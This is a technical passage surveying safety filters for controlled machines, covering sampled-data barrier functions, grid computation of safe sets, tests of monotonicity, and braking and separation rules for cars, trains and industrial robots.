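A digital controller measures the state, chooses an input, and holds it until the next measurement. The barrier condition may be true at one measurement and become false before the next. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, point out that meeting the condition only at the sampling times is not enough for safety.

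In the car example with γ = 2, the formula allows 4 m/s² at 20 m/s and 50 metres, but the exact limit for an input held for half a second is 3.6 m/s². If the car accelerates at 4 m/s² for that long, it reaches 22 m/s with 39.5 metres left but needs 40.3 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 3.2 m/s despite full braking. A controller that updated continuously would have kept the car safe by lowering the limit as the speed rose and the gap closed.

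One repair adds a margin for what can happen between samples. Breeden and colleagues derive several, and the third of their methods is simple enough to work out for the car. Written in terms of B, it requires at each sampling time that

dB/dt ≥ −(c/T)B + (T/2)η,

where c is a number above 0 and at most 1, and η is the fastest rate at which dB/dt itself can fall during the step. For the car, dB/dt falls at the rate a(a + b)/b while the acceleration a is held. This rate is highest at the maximum acceleration of 4 m/s², so η is 6.67 m/s². With c = 1 and T = 0.5 s, the condition is the one for γ = 2 plus a margin of 1.67 m/s. At 20 m/s, the margin lowers the limit on acceleration by 0.5 m/s², from 4 to 3.5 at a gap of 50 metres, just under the exact limit.

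The table gives the limits in m/s² at a speed of 20 m/s. A negative limit means that the car has to brake.

| Gap | Exact limit, input held for 0.5 s | Barrier, γ = 1 | Barrier, γ = 2 | γ = 2 with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 m | −6.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 | −6.5 |
| 40 m | −1.9 | −4.0 | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| 45 m | 0.9 | −2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 50 m | 3.6 | −1.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The uncorrected barrier with γ = 2 happens to be safe at 40 metres, but not at 45 or 50 metres. A test that concentrates on short gaps, where a collision seems most likely, can therefore easily miss the errors.

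The margin makes a thin strip at the edge of K* unusable. At 33.3 metres, the corrected condition requires 6.5 m/s² of braking, but the car can manage only 6. The car can meet the condition only where B is at least T²η/2, or 0.83 metres. The width of the strip grows with the square of the sampling time, and at twenty updates a second it would be about 8 millimetres. In the older approach that Breeden and colleagues set out to improve, the strip shrinks only in proportion to the sampling time. They also prove that the margin of their third method is at most half that of their first method, a refinement of the older approach. In their simulations of a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning to a new orientation, their methods completed tasks on which existing ones failed.

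Another repair checks the predicted state at the end of the step. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) compares the barrier function at consecutive sampling times and limits how far it may drop while the input is held. Checking only at sampling times can miss a violation between them, a problem that *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) describes in discrete-time designs. The zero-order method therefore adds a small buffer to the condition.

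The car needs no buffer. Since it cannot brake harder than b, dB/dt is never positive, and B is smallest at the end of the step. Requiring B ≥ 0 there gives

h − (v + w)T/2 − w²/(2b) ≥ 0,

which is the condition derived earlier from a single braking run. A barrier function evaluated one step ahead and a simulation of the fallback thus produce the same limit, provided that the barrier function describes K* exactly and the condition permits B to fall all the way to zero in one step.

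### Computing K* on a grid

If a system has no single lowest input or no single worst disturbance, and no barrier function is known for it, an engineer can compute K* directly. The standard procedure is a fixed-point iteration that starts with the whole safe set and discards every state from which no input is certain to keep the next state in the set. It then repeats the test on the smaller set, because states that passed before may now fail. When a round discards nothing, the procedure stops, and the remaining states form K*.

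In the car example, at 20 m/s and with half-second steps, the first round discards states with a gap below 9.25 metres, because even full braking would lead to a collision within half a second. The next five rounds raise the minimum gap to 17, 23.25, 28, 31.25 and 33 metres. The seventh round raises it to the stopping distance of 33.3 metres, and for this speed the minimum gap stays there.

A computer does this on a grid of finitely many cells. For the result to hold for the real system, the model has to overestimate where the system can go from each cell by including every cell it might reach under any disturbance. This makes the computed set somewhat smaller than the true K*. The main difficulty is that each additional state variable multiplies the number of cells. Wabersich and colleagues used a related method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, for their pendulum, which has two state variables.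 The method computes the best safety margin that control can maintain from each state, and it took about a minute on a laptop for a grid of 101 by 201 points.

Monotonicity reduces the work because K* is a lower set, which is fully determined by its upper boundary. Saoud and Arcak trace this boundary with simulated runs. If a safe run returns to or below an earlier state, then all its states and those below them are in K*, as with an s-sequence. If a state leads out of the safe set whatever the controller does, every state above it is outside K*. Each test therefore classifies many states at once, and the search continues in the undecided region between the two groups until the region's width falls below a chosen precision ε. This produces a controlled invariant set that falls short of K* by at most ε. The main loop of their published pseudocode swaps the updates to the two groups, apparently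 a misprint, since the accompanying explanation gives them correctly.

The paper tests the method on its car-following problem, where a simple formula for the boundary allows a fair check of accuracy. With a precision of 1.5, the computed set is visibly smaller than K*, and with 0.01 the two almost coincide. The paper reports no computing time for this example. On a different task, verifying that a given set is controlled invariant for a system with two modes, the method took 0.18 seconds and the classical fixed-point iteration took almost one second.

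The lazy fixed-point algorithm keeps the round-by-round procedure but stores only the maximal cells of the current set. It tests each stored cell and replaces any that fails with the neighbours one step below it, leaving out those that another stored cell already covers. On a grid with N cells along each of d axes, it stores on the order of N^(d−1) cells, compared with N^d for the whole grid. But it may have to compare a next state with every stored cell to check whether that state is in the set, so the work of one round can reach the order of N^(2(d−1)). It also has to process the cells one after another, since each deletion changes the list.

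Sonmez and colleagues remove both obstacles by storing the set as a table of heights, one for each column of cells along a chosen axis. Checking whether a state is in the set takes one lookup and one comparison. In every round, the cells that pass the test form an unbroken stretch from the bottom of each column, so a binary search finds the new height. For a cube with 1,000 cells along each side, this means about ten tests for each of a million columns, instead of processing a billion cells. The columns are independent within a round, so a graphics processor can update many at once. The work per round falls to the order of N^(d−1) log N, and Sonmez and colleagues prove that the final set is the same as the lazy algorithm's.

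The cruise-control benchmark has three state variables: the gap, the car's own speed and the leader's speed. The safe set already requires the gap to be at least the worst-case braking distance, and the disturbance covers both the leader's braking and uncertainty about the vehicle's parameters. A larger version adds the torques on the two cars' wheels, which respond to commands with a delay. The baselines are the original lazy algorithm and a stronger algorithm that follows the same sequence of deletions but uses the table of heights for its look-ups. All experiments ran on a computer with an Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU and an AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D CPU, with a 20-minute time limit.

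| Problem | Grid cells | Lazy algorithm | Lazy with heights | Threshold iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 3 variables | 10⁶ | 63.1 s | 0.106 s | 0.003 s |
| Cruise control, 3 variables | 10⁹ | did not finish | 126 s | 0.017 s |
| Cruise control, 3 variables | 10¹⁴ | did not finish | did not finish | 7.94 s |
| Cruise control, 5 variables | 10⁶ | 299 s | 0.457 s | 0.003 s |
| Cruise control, 5 variables | 10⁹ | did not finish | 410 s | 0.143 s |
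| Cruise control, 5 variables | 10¹¹ | did not finish | did not finish | 4.94 s |

On the smallest three-variable grid, the table of heights alone makes the lazy algorithm about 600 times as fast, and updating all columns together makes it another 33 times as fast. On the grid with a billion cells, updating the columns together adds a factor of nearly 7,500. Part of that gain comes from the hardware, because the baseline must process its cells in sequence and cannot use thousands of parallel processors. The new method is limited by memory, since the table needs an entry for every column, however simple the boundary is, and must fit in the graphics processor's 32 GB.

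This speed lets a controller recompute K* while it runs. Sonmez and colleagues simulate a car that waits for one oncoming vehicle to pass and then turns left before a second one arrives. Whenever the measured speed of the oncoming traffic changes by more than 0.2 m/s, the program recomputes the sets on grids of ten billion cells. The computation took an average of 77 milliseconds for waiting and 62 for going. Each fits within the controller's 100-millisecond step, but together they take 139 milliseconds and exceed it.

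The paper acknowledges that its demonstration does not amount to a safe controller. The algorithm returns a set of states but no rule for choosing inputs. The controller used in the demonstration simulates several thousand random input sequences at each step and adds a large penalty for states outside the set, but it can still choose a sequence that leaves the set if every alternative scores worse. The paper therefore claims no formal guarantee for the car's actual behaviour. A guarantee would require a hard constraint on the next state or a backup policy that keeps the system in the set.

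### From K* to the bound

A table of K* can provide that hard constraint through another bisection, this time over the input u. For each candidate u, the program computes the next state under the highest disturbance and looks it up in the table. If that state is in K*, u is safe and the program tries a higher input; otherwise it tries a lower one. Each trial takes one step of the model and one comparison, because the table replaces the long simulation of the fallback. Ten trials again give ū(x) to within 0.01 m/s² for the car.

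The grid makes this limit slightly stricter than the exact one. Unless the next state lies on a grid point, the program rounds it up to the less safe side. With speed cells 0.1 m/s wide and a time step of half a second, this rounding can lower the acceleration limit by up to 0.2 m/s². The set itself is also slightly smaller because the program computed it from a rounded model. A finer grid reduces both effects.

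The final bisection needs a stronger assumption than the computation of K*. The threshold iteration requires monotonicity only in the state, so it also works for systems in which more input is sometimes safer. For those systems, the program has to check each available input separately, and the safe inputs may not form an interval. In the left-turn problem, a car that must go ahead of one vehicle and wait for another has both a lower and an upper limit on torque, and there may be no torque that satisfies both.

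## How can monotonicity be checked?

Bisection does not reveal whether the safe inputs form an interval. Suppose a controller can choose inputs from 0 to 8, and in the current state only those from 0 to 2 and from 3 to 6 are safe. Input 0 passes and 8 fails. Bisection then tries 4 and 6, which pass, and 7, 6.5 and 6.25, which fail, so it sets the upper bound at 6. A filter with this bound allows 2.5, which is unsafe. No trial fell between 0 and 4, so the results show no problem. Monotonicity therefore has to be established separately, by a proof from the model or, failing that, by tests.

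### The signs of the derivatives

For a differentiable model in discrete time, Saoud and Arcak give a test that uses only signs. Every component of the next state must have a nonnegative partial derivative with respect to every state component, every input and every disturbance:

∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ ≥ 0, ∂fᵢ/∂uₖ ≥ 0, ∂fᵢ/∂dₗ ≥ 0.

Dropping the conditions on u or d gives the tests for the weaker monotonicity classes. The test works because no component of f can decrease along a straight line from a lower point to a higher one. The line must stay in the region where the sign conditions hold, which it does if the region is a box.

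For the car, take the flipped gap z = −h, the speed v, the acceleration a and, as the disturbance, the leader's speed with its sign flipped, d = −v_L. After a step of length T,

z⁺ = z + Tv + (T²/2)a + Td and v⁺ = v + Ta.

The derivatives of z⁺ with respect to z, v, a and d are 1, T, T²/2 and T. Those of v⁺ are 0, 1, T and 0. None is negative, so the model is fully monotone. If the car stops during the step, it covers v²/(2|a|) instead of Tv + (T²/2)a. This distance also increases with v and a, and the two formulas give the same value when the car stops exactly at the end of the step, so the model remains monotone.

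Physical models are often differential equations, dx/dt = F(x, u, d). For these, *Monotone Control Systems* (Angeli and Sontag) proves that the diagonal terms ∂Fᵢ/∂xᵢ may have any sign. Only the effects of the inputs on the state, and of each state component on the others, have to be nonnegative. Suppose two runs start in order. Because the runs are continuous, their values of xᵢ must become equal before the order in that component can reverse. At that moment xᵢ is the same in both runs, so only the other state components and the inputs can make it rise faster in one run than in the other.

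In discrete time, the check must include the diagonal terms of the Jacobian, because two trajectories can jump past each other without being equal at any step. The equation dx/dt = −x preserves the order of its trajectories, but the discrete system x⁺ = −x maps 1 and 2 to −1 and −2, reversing their order. Saoud and colleagues include the diagonal terms in their discrete-time formula, but a later remark mentions only the off-diagonal terms, and a check based on that remark would wrongly accept x⁺ = −x.

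### How a long time step can destroy the order

The difference matters as soon as someone turns a differential equation into a discrete model. The simplest way is an Euler step, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during the step:

f(x, u, d) = x + T·F(x, u, d).

If F passes the continuous-time test, the off-diagonal terms and the input terms of f are nonnegative for every T. The diagonal terms are 1 + T·∂Fᵢ/∂xᵢ, and they are nonnegative only if

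T ≤ 1/r,

where r is the largest value that −∂Fᵢ/∂xᵢ takes for any component in the region of interest. If r is zero or negative, any step will do. For a single variable, a paper on option pricing, *Functional co-monotony of processes with applications to peacocks and barrier options* (2012), gives a similar condition. It requires T to be less than 1/L, where L bounds the slope of F in both directions. This can be stricter than necessary, because steep upward slopes do no harm.

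Slow effects rarely cause trouble. If air drag slows a car by 0.0003v² m/s², then r at 20 m/s is 0.012 per second, and steps of more than a minute would still keep the order. Actuators are much faster. Suppose the braking torque β approaches the commanded torque u with a time constant of 0.2 seconds, so that dβ/dt = 5(u − β). The Euler model is

β⁺ = (1 − 5T)β + 5Tu,

which is monotone only for steps of up to 0.2 seconds. With half-second steps, the coefficient of β is −1.5, so raising the present torque by 100 newton metres lowers the predicted next torque by 150.

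The brakes don't behave like this. The exact solution has the coefficient e^(−2.5), about 0.08, and is monotone for every step length. In general, if a differential equation is monotone and the controller holds its input between updates, the exact one-step model is monotone too. A program that can't solve the equation exactly can divide the half second into three Euler steps of a sixth of a second. Each step preserves the order, so the combined half-second step does too.

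*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* uses the same actuator model with a general rate λ in place of 5. The paper describes the next actuator state as a weighted average of the present state and the input, which is true only if Tλ is at most 1. Its analysis of a flexible aircraft wing uses time steps of T = 0.001 seconds, which satisfies this condition for rates up to 1,000 per second. Anyone reusing the method with longer steps would have to check the condition again.

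### Finding the order with a signed graph

A model can fail the derivative test merely because someone chose the wrong direction for a variable. With the unflipped gap h, the car's speed has a negative effect, since dh/dt = v_L − v. Angeli and Sontag extend their test to flipped coordinates. If sᵢ is −1 for a flipped quantity and +1 for any other, the condition on two different state components becomes

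sᵢsⱼ · ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ ≥ 0,

and the condition on the inputs changes in the same way. Trying every combination of signs would take 2ⁿ attempts for n quantities, but a graph gives the answer directly.

The graph has a node for each quantity and an arrow from one quantity to another wherever the first affects the second's rate of change. An arrow is marked plus if the effect is positive and minus if it is negative. In continuous time, a quantity's effect on itself needs no arrow. The method requires each effect to keep its sign throughout the region. Sontag (2025), in *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology*, calls the graph balanced if every loop, regardless of the direction of its arrows, contains an even number of minus signs. The system is monotone for some choice of flips exactly when its graph is balanced. *Oscillations in I/O monotone systems under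 negative feedback* states the same test for graphs that include the inputs and outputs.

An unbalanced graph alone does not determine the direction of an effect. In an example from Sontag, quantity 1 raises quantities 2 and 3. Quantity 3 raises quantity 4, but quantity 2 lowers it, so the two paths from 1 to 4 have opposite signs. Doubling the starting value of quantity 1 raises quantity 4 if quantity 3 has the stronger effect on it, and lowers quantity 4 if quantity 2 does.

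In car following, the input is the car's acceleration a and the disturbance is the leader's acceleration a_L. There are four effects:

| Effect | Original sign | Sign after flipping h, v_L and a_L |
|---|---|---|
| a on v | + | + |
| v on h | − | + |
| v_L on h | + | + |
| a_L on v_L | + | + |

The edges form a single chain from a through v, h and v_L to a_L. A chain has no loops, so the graph is balanced. We find the flips by starting at a with a plus and following the chain, keeping the sign across each plus edge and changing it across each minus edge. This gives plus for a and v, and minus for h, v_L and a_L. Smith and colleagues use the same order for the states.

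Starting with a minus at *a* would reverse the order, so that braking counts as high. According to *Monotone and near-monotone network structure (part I)*, a connected graph allows at most these two orders. The safety requirement determines which one to use, because the safe set must be a lower set. "Keep a positive gap" fits the first order. If the requirement also includes a minimum speed that the car could fall below, neither order fits.

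Adding effects to the model can preserve the balance or upset it. A car close behind a truck meets less air resistance, so a longer gap lowers the car's acceleration. This adds a second minus edge between h and v. The loop of two minus edges is balanced, and the order stays the same. If the leader speeds up when someone follows too closely, a longer gap lowers the leader's acceleration, while a faster leader lengthens the gap. That loop has one minus sign, so no choice of flips makes the model monotone.

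For a discrete-time model, the test fails if a quantity has a negative effect on its own next value, because that effect is a loop with one minus sign. A failed test rules out only orders that compare states coordinate by coordinate. Saoud and Arcak note that a change of variables, or a physical law that keeps some total constant, can reveal monotonicity hidden in the original coordinates.

### Proving the signs over a whole region

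In the car model, the signs of the derivatives are obvious from the formulas. In a more complicated model, a derivative's sign may be hard to see, and evaluating the derivative at a thousand points doesn't determine its sign between them. Interval arithmetic covers the points in between by replacing each variable with its whole range and calculating a range that is certain to contain every value of the derivative.

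For inputs u from 0 to 1, a system with next state x + u³/3 − u²/2 + u/2 has derivative u² − u + 1/2 with respect to u. Since u² is between 0 and 1 and −u is between −1 and 0, interval arithmetic places the derivative between −0.5 and 1.5. These bounds allow negative values, so they don't prove that the next state increases with u. The derivative's true minimum is 0.25, but the calculation misses this because it treats the two occurrences of u as if they could vary separately.

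Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the region where the answer is unclear. For inputs from 0 to 0.5, the lower bound on the derivative is 0, so no further split is needed. For inputs from 0.5 to 1, it is −0.25, so the program splits that half again and gets lower bounds of 0 and 0.0625 for the two quarters. None of the three remaining pieces has a negative lower bound, so the next state never falls as u rises. If the upper bound on the derivative is below zero on any piece, the model is not monotone there, and the program can report that piece.

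The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Cutting each of six variables into ten parts, for example, gives a million pieces. The search may also never finish if the derivative touches zero inside the region. If the derivative is u² − u + 1/4, which is zero at u = 0.5, every piece just above 0.5 has a negative lower bound, however small the piece. The program can then prove only that the derivative is above some small negative number.

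A satisfiability solver can search the region for a state and an input at which the derivative is negative. If it proves that there are none, the model is monotone in u throughout the region. If it finds one, the engineer has a counterexample. The region must contain every state and input compared in the safety argument. If K* is already known to be a lower set, the derivatives with respect to u are enough to show that the safe inputs form a lower set too.

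### Neural network models

When the model is a neural network, the engineer can either train it without constraining it to be monotone and check it afterwards, or build it so that it is always monotone.

Checking monotonicity afterwards is difficult in the worst case. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) considers networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Wurm proves that deciding whether the outputs never fall when one chosen input rises within a region bounded by linear inequalities is co-NP-complete, and notes that earlier work on rules extracted from networks had already shown this. A violation is easy to confirm by running the network on the two inputs, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can settle the question quickly for every network.

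The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a network. A subnetwork g(z) is zero everywhere if the puzzle has no solution and reaches 1 for some z if it has one. The full network outputs ReLU(g(z) − t), where t is an extra input between 0 and 1. If g(z) is always zero, the output is zero for every t. If some z makes g(z) positive, the output at that z falls as t rises from zero, which violates monotonicity. Finding a violation therefore amounts to solving the puzzle.

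Checking a particular network can still be feasible even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Wurm shows that checking monotonicity has the same complexity as checking whether a network's outputs stay within given limits, so existing verification tools, which use satisfiability solving, mixed-integer programming, or branch and bound, can do both. Networks with smooth sigmoid units are even harder to check, which in Wurm's view is why existing checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or aren't guaranteed to always reach an answer.

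*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) uses mixed-integer programming to search for an input at which monotonicity fails. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and the network is linear once every unit's state is fixed. The program represents these states with integer variables. For smooth activation functions, the paper uses piecewise linear upper bounds. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) takes an approach that Wurm describes as repairing violations during training.

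Building monotonicity into the network avoids the search. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) uses a known construction that replaces every weight by its absolute value. With nonnegative weights and increasing activation functions, raising an input to a layer never lowers its outputs, so the whole network is monotone whatever training does to the weights. If every unit is a ReLU, such a network can only represent convex functions, whose slope never decreases, so it can't represent a motor whose response levels off. Including other increasing activation functions removes this limit.

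Many systems aren't monotone, and the new part of the 2026 paper is a method for modelling these by training two monotone networks and subtracting one from the other. For a box of inputs, the output can't exceed the first network's value at the top corner minus the second's value at the bottom corner, and swapping the corners gives a lower bound. Fingerhut and colleagues tested the design on a pendulum, which isn't monotone, and on a system of tanks, which is. With three layers, it explained 98.8 per cent of the variation in the pendulum data, compared with 99.4 per cent for an ordinary network. For the tanks, both figures were above 99.9 per cent. The loss of accuracy was small, but both systems are much simpler than a car in traffic.

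The same subtraction can make the result monotone in the control input alone. If the second network doesn't receive u, the difference never falls as u rises, but it can rise or fall with the state.

All of these guarantees apply only to the network, and the machine it models may behave differently. A network that is monotone by construction stays monotone even if the machine isn't, and the only sign of the mismatch is a poor fit to some of the data. If the network is trained without this constraint, the engineer may see a violation, though it could come from either the machine or a training error.

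### Testing with ordered pairs

One can still test a model that has no usable formula, such as a large simulator, by running it from two points and checking that the next states are in the same order as the points. Each point consists of a state, an input and a disturbance, and one point must be at or below the other. A single violation disproves monotonicity for that model.

Most pairs of independently drawn points are useless for testing monotonicity because they are not comparable. Two uniformly random points in a three-dimensional box are comparable a quarter of the time, but in ten dimensions only once in 512. It is better to draw one point and raise some of its coordinates to get the second. Small rises in a single coordinate are enough in principle, because if a large rise in several coordinates lowers the next state, at least one of the small steps along the way must lower it too.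 On a real machine, however, noise can hide the effect of a small step and testers cannot replay exactly the same disturbance, so they need larger steps or many repetitions.

If N independent pairs show no violation, the true violation rate is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. At a violation rate of p, the probability of seeing no violation in N pairs is (1 − p)^N. For p = 3/N, this is just under 5 per cent, because e⁻³ is about 0.0498. A thousand pairs with no violation give a limit of 0.3 per cent.

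The figure applies only to pairs drawn in the same way as those in the test, and it does not describe the worst case. If one pair in a thousand violates the order, a test of a thousand pairs still has about a 37 per cent chance of finding no violations. Even at a rate of 0.3 per cent, a filter that compares ten such pairs per second would encounter a violation every 33 seconds on average. A learned controller may also spend much of its time in states that the test rarely sampled, particularly if training has rewarded it for getting close to the limit.

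### Testing the safety verdict itself

The filter needs only single crossing, meaning that inputs change at most once, from safe to unsafe, as u rises. One can test this by fixing a state, sweeping u from its lowest to its highest value, and recording whether each input is safe. Any change from unsafe to safe refutes single crossing.

For the inputs from 0 to 8 in the earlier example, a sweep in steps of 0.5 finds the gap because it includes 2.5, but a sweep in steps of 1 misses it because 2 and 3 are both safe. A sweep is certain to find a gap only if the gap is wider than the step. Each sweep also covers only one state, so the engineer has to repeat it in many states, and the 3/N rule then applies to the states.

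The safety verdicts used in the test must come from a method that doesn't assume the monotonicity being tested. Simulating full braking after the candidate input does assume it, because if the system isn't monotone in the input, a run can fail under full braking even though another choice would have kept it safe. A table of K* is a better source if the program that computed it tried all the inputs and relied on monotonicity only in the state.

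### Proof, test or assumption

Papers that rely on monotonicity differ in how they justify it. Angeli and Sontag prove it for a system with two quantities, x₁ and x₂, and a nonnegative input u:

dx₁/dt = −uθ₁(x₁) + θ₂(1 − x₁ − x₂)

dx₂/dt = uθ₃(1 − x₁ − x₂) − θ₄(x₂)

The four functions θ are increasing and equal to zero at zero. Raising x₂ lowers the first rate, raising x₁ lowers the second, and raising u lowers the first and raises the second. Reversing the sign of x₁ makes all four effects nonnegative. The proof does not require measured values for the functions θ, so it also covers systems with uncertain parameters.

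*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* describes two checks. The first is a program that takes a single data point and searches for an input that violates monotonicity relative to it. If the program finds no violation, none exists for that point, but other points may still have violations. The second check can prove monotonicity over the whole domain.

The wing-control paper, *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*, assumes that the state of the actuators affects acceleration monotonically, and derives from the actuator model that the control input does too. The paper warns that the assumption may fail for strongly nonlinear systems or for several inputs that affect one another. It also lists control reversal among the dangers of flexible wings. This happens when the air load on a deflected flap twists the wing so far that the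 flap has the opposite of its intended effect. More input then pushes the wing the other way, so the upper limit on the input has to become a lower limit.

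## In which physical systems is monotonicity assumed, and does it hold?

Engineers set upper limits on inputs in many machines without computing the sign of a derivative. The published rules for cars, trains, industrial robots, battery chargers and insulin pumps are precise enough to show what engineers assume about smaller inputs and where that assumption fails.

### Road vehicles

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules for automated cars from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define the safe distance behind another car by a worst case. The leader brakes as hard as a_max,brake. The follower accelerates at up to a_max,accel for a response time ρ, and then brakes at a_min,brake or harder until it stops. If the rear car's speed is v_r and the front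 car's is v_f, the follower needs a gap of

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_max,accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_max,accel)² / (2a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2a_max,brake),

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance from the earlier braking calculation, with the response time in place of the time step. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s and the response time is 0.5 seconds. If the follower can accelerate at 4 m/s² and brake at 6, and the leader can brake at 8, the follower needs 25.8 metres.

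The input is the follower's acceleration, lower acceleration is safer, and the bound depends on the gap and the two vehicles' speeds. While the gap is long enough, the follower may accelerate at up to a_max,accel. Once the gap becomes too short, the follower has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at a_min,brake or harder until the gap is safe again. This bound changes suddenly between two levels, whereas ū(x) falls gradually between them. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that the required responses may reduce comfort and increase fuel consumption. *ScenePilot* (2026) adds that the formula can overestimate the necessary distance in near misses, because the follower may not accelerate while it reacts and may brake harder than the minimum.

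When several cars are nearby, each one sets an upper bound on the follower's acceleration, and the follower obeys the smallest. This satisfies every rule because each rule only limits acceleration from above. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that would also make a car speed up when another approaches fast from behind, and reject it. Under that rule, the car could have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front, and a planner would have to consider all the vehicles together.

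Monotonicity here follows from mechanics, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rule for two cars driving in the same direction. The proof assumes that the leader brakes no harder than a_max,brake, which the follower cannot know. Setting that parameter to infinity treats every leader as a stationary obstacle and increases the gap in the example from 25.8 to 50.8 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that such a rule would not allow normal traffic, and want regulators to choose the values.

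The main exception is a collision from behind, where the lowest input (the hardest braking) can cause a crash that a higher input avoids. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s with an obstacle 60 metres ahead and another car 15 metres behind it at the same speed. The driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the first car also brakes at 6 m/s², the car behind hits it after three seconds, at a relative speed of 6 m/s. If the first car brakes at only 4 m/s², it stops ten metres short of the obstacle, and the gap behind it never falls below nine metres.

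*Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) describes how drivers' response delays add up along a queue of cars, so that the first follower may stop in time while cars farther back collide. RSS handles this by assigning responsibility. A driver must not hit anyone from behind, so the rear car must keep a safe distance, and a separate rule requires every car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. For the car in front, "less acceleration is safer" is therefore partly a claim about who is to blame for a rear-end collision.

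### Trains

The European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises a train's speed and position, and applies the emergency brake if the driver brakes too late. According to the EU railway agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), the on-board computer calculates several times per second how far the train would travel if the computer commanded the emergency brake now. The calculation accounts for possible error in the measured speed and for the time the brakes take to build up, during which the train may still be accelerating. If the calculated distance reaches the target, the computer overrides the driver. The bound on acceleration is therefore again a switch that depends on position, speed, current acceleration and the track ahead.

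In *European Train Control System*, Platzer and Quesel used the theorem prover KeYmaera to study a simplified model of this controller. Each train has a movement authority, which is permission to run up to a point e and to pass it at no more than speed d. Trains can't collide if no two authorities overlap and every train stays within its own, so it is enough to prove that a single train obeys its authority. The train can accelerate at up to A and brake at up to b, and its controller checks the situation at least every ε seconds. The controller must start braking when the distance to e falls to a threshold SB.

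Platzer and Quesel show that the protocol is unsafe without further conditions on such parameters, which the official specification doesn't state. They derive a condition on SB that is both necessary and sufficient for safe driving. We can find the threshold for their model by letting the train accelerate at A for ε seconds and then brake from v + Aε down to d:

SB ≥ (v² − d²)/(2b) + (A/b + 1)·(Aε²/2 + εv).

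The first term is the braking distance, and the second is the extra distance needed because checks happen only every ε seconds. For a train that has to stop from 40 m/s, with b = 0.7 m/s², A = 0.5 m/s² and one second between checks, the two terms are 1,143 and 69 metres. Platzer and Quesel also extend their proofs to a common type of speed controller and to disturbances such as wind and friction.

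Gradients change these numbers a great deal. ETCS adds the effect of the slope to the guaranteed braking rate,

A_safe(v, d) = A_brake_safe(v) + A_gradient(d),

where d is now the position along the track. On a two per cent descent, gravity takes about 0.2 m/s² from the brakes, and the stopping distance in the example rises from 1,143 to 1,588 metres. On a two per cent climb it falls to 893. CLEARSY, a company that builds safety-critical railway software, warns that gradients can double the distance.

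Monotonicity still holds on gradients. As on level ground, a train that accelerates less passes every later point at the same speed or slower, so the safe accelerations form an interval for any gradient profile.

The order of the states may not be preserved where a descent levels out, because a train farther along the track is pulled downhill less than a train behind it. Speed therefore rises more slowly closer to the target, and the model fails the derivative test. K* is still a lower set if the brakes are stronger than gravity on every slope, because each additional metre of track then helps the train to stop.

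Poor adhesion is a more serious exception. If braking requires more force than the rails can transmit, the wheels slide, and sliding wheels usually grip less than rolling ones. More braking effort then produces less deceleration, so full braking is no longer the safest input. Wheel-slide protection counters this by briefly releasing the brakes on a sliding axle.

ETCS reduces the nominal braking rate by two correction factors rather than modelling the sliding. The factor for dry rails comes from a statistical simulation of how brake components vary. Its confidence level is the probability that one emergency stop achieves at least the reduced rate. The factor for wet rails comes from field tests of the wheel-slide protection because, according to ERA, braking on wet rails remains extremely difficult to model. With a nominal rate of 1 m/s² and factors of 0.8 and 0.9, both applied in full, the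 computer would use a rate of 0.72 m/s².

These margins can make ETCS intervene unnecessarily. *ETCS Braking curves*, by the Czech signalling supplier AŽD, gives the example of a train braking gently and steadily that would stop about 30 metres before its target. ETCS may still intervene, which AŽD attributes to two assumptions in the calculation that are stricter than necessary. Marek and Bartholomeus (2024) list three related questions for future versions: how to account for a train's actual deceleration, how to avoid assuming the worst gradient under the train, and whether the system can handle adhesion better. ERA notes that frequent emergency stops can damage trains and track, which is why some trains apply the ordinary service brake first.

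### Robots near people

An industrial robot that shares a space with people may use speed and separation monitoring, which makes the robot slow down as someone approaches and stop before they can touch. The rule is part of ISO 10218-2, the international standard for robot installations. Its 2025 edition took over the method from an earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. The input is the robot's speed along its planned path, and lower is safer. The distance between robot and person must be at least

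S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Here S_h is how far the person can walk before the robot has stopped, S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts braking, and S_s is its stopping distance. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the area before the sensor detects it, and the two Z terms cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system does not measure the person's speed, it uses a default of 1.6 m/s towards the robot.

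Suppose the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², and the last three terms add up to 0.2 metres. At speed v it then needs

S = 0.36 + 0.5v + v²/8

metres. Solving for v turns the required distance into an upper bound on speed. At a distance of 1.5 metres the robot may move at 1.6 m/s, at 0.6 metres it may move at 0.4 m/s, and at 0.36 metres it must stand still. The bound depends on the distance, on how fast the person approaches and, for a real arm, on its load and posture, since a heavily loaded or outstretched arm takes longer to stop.

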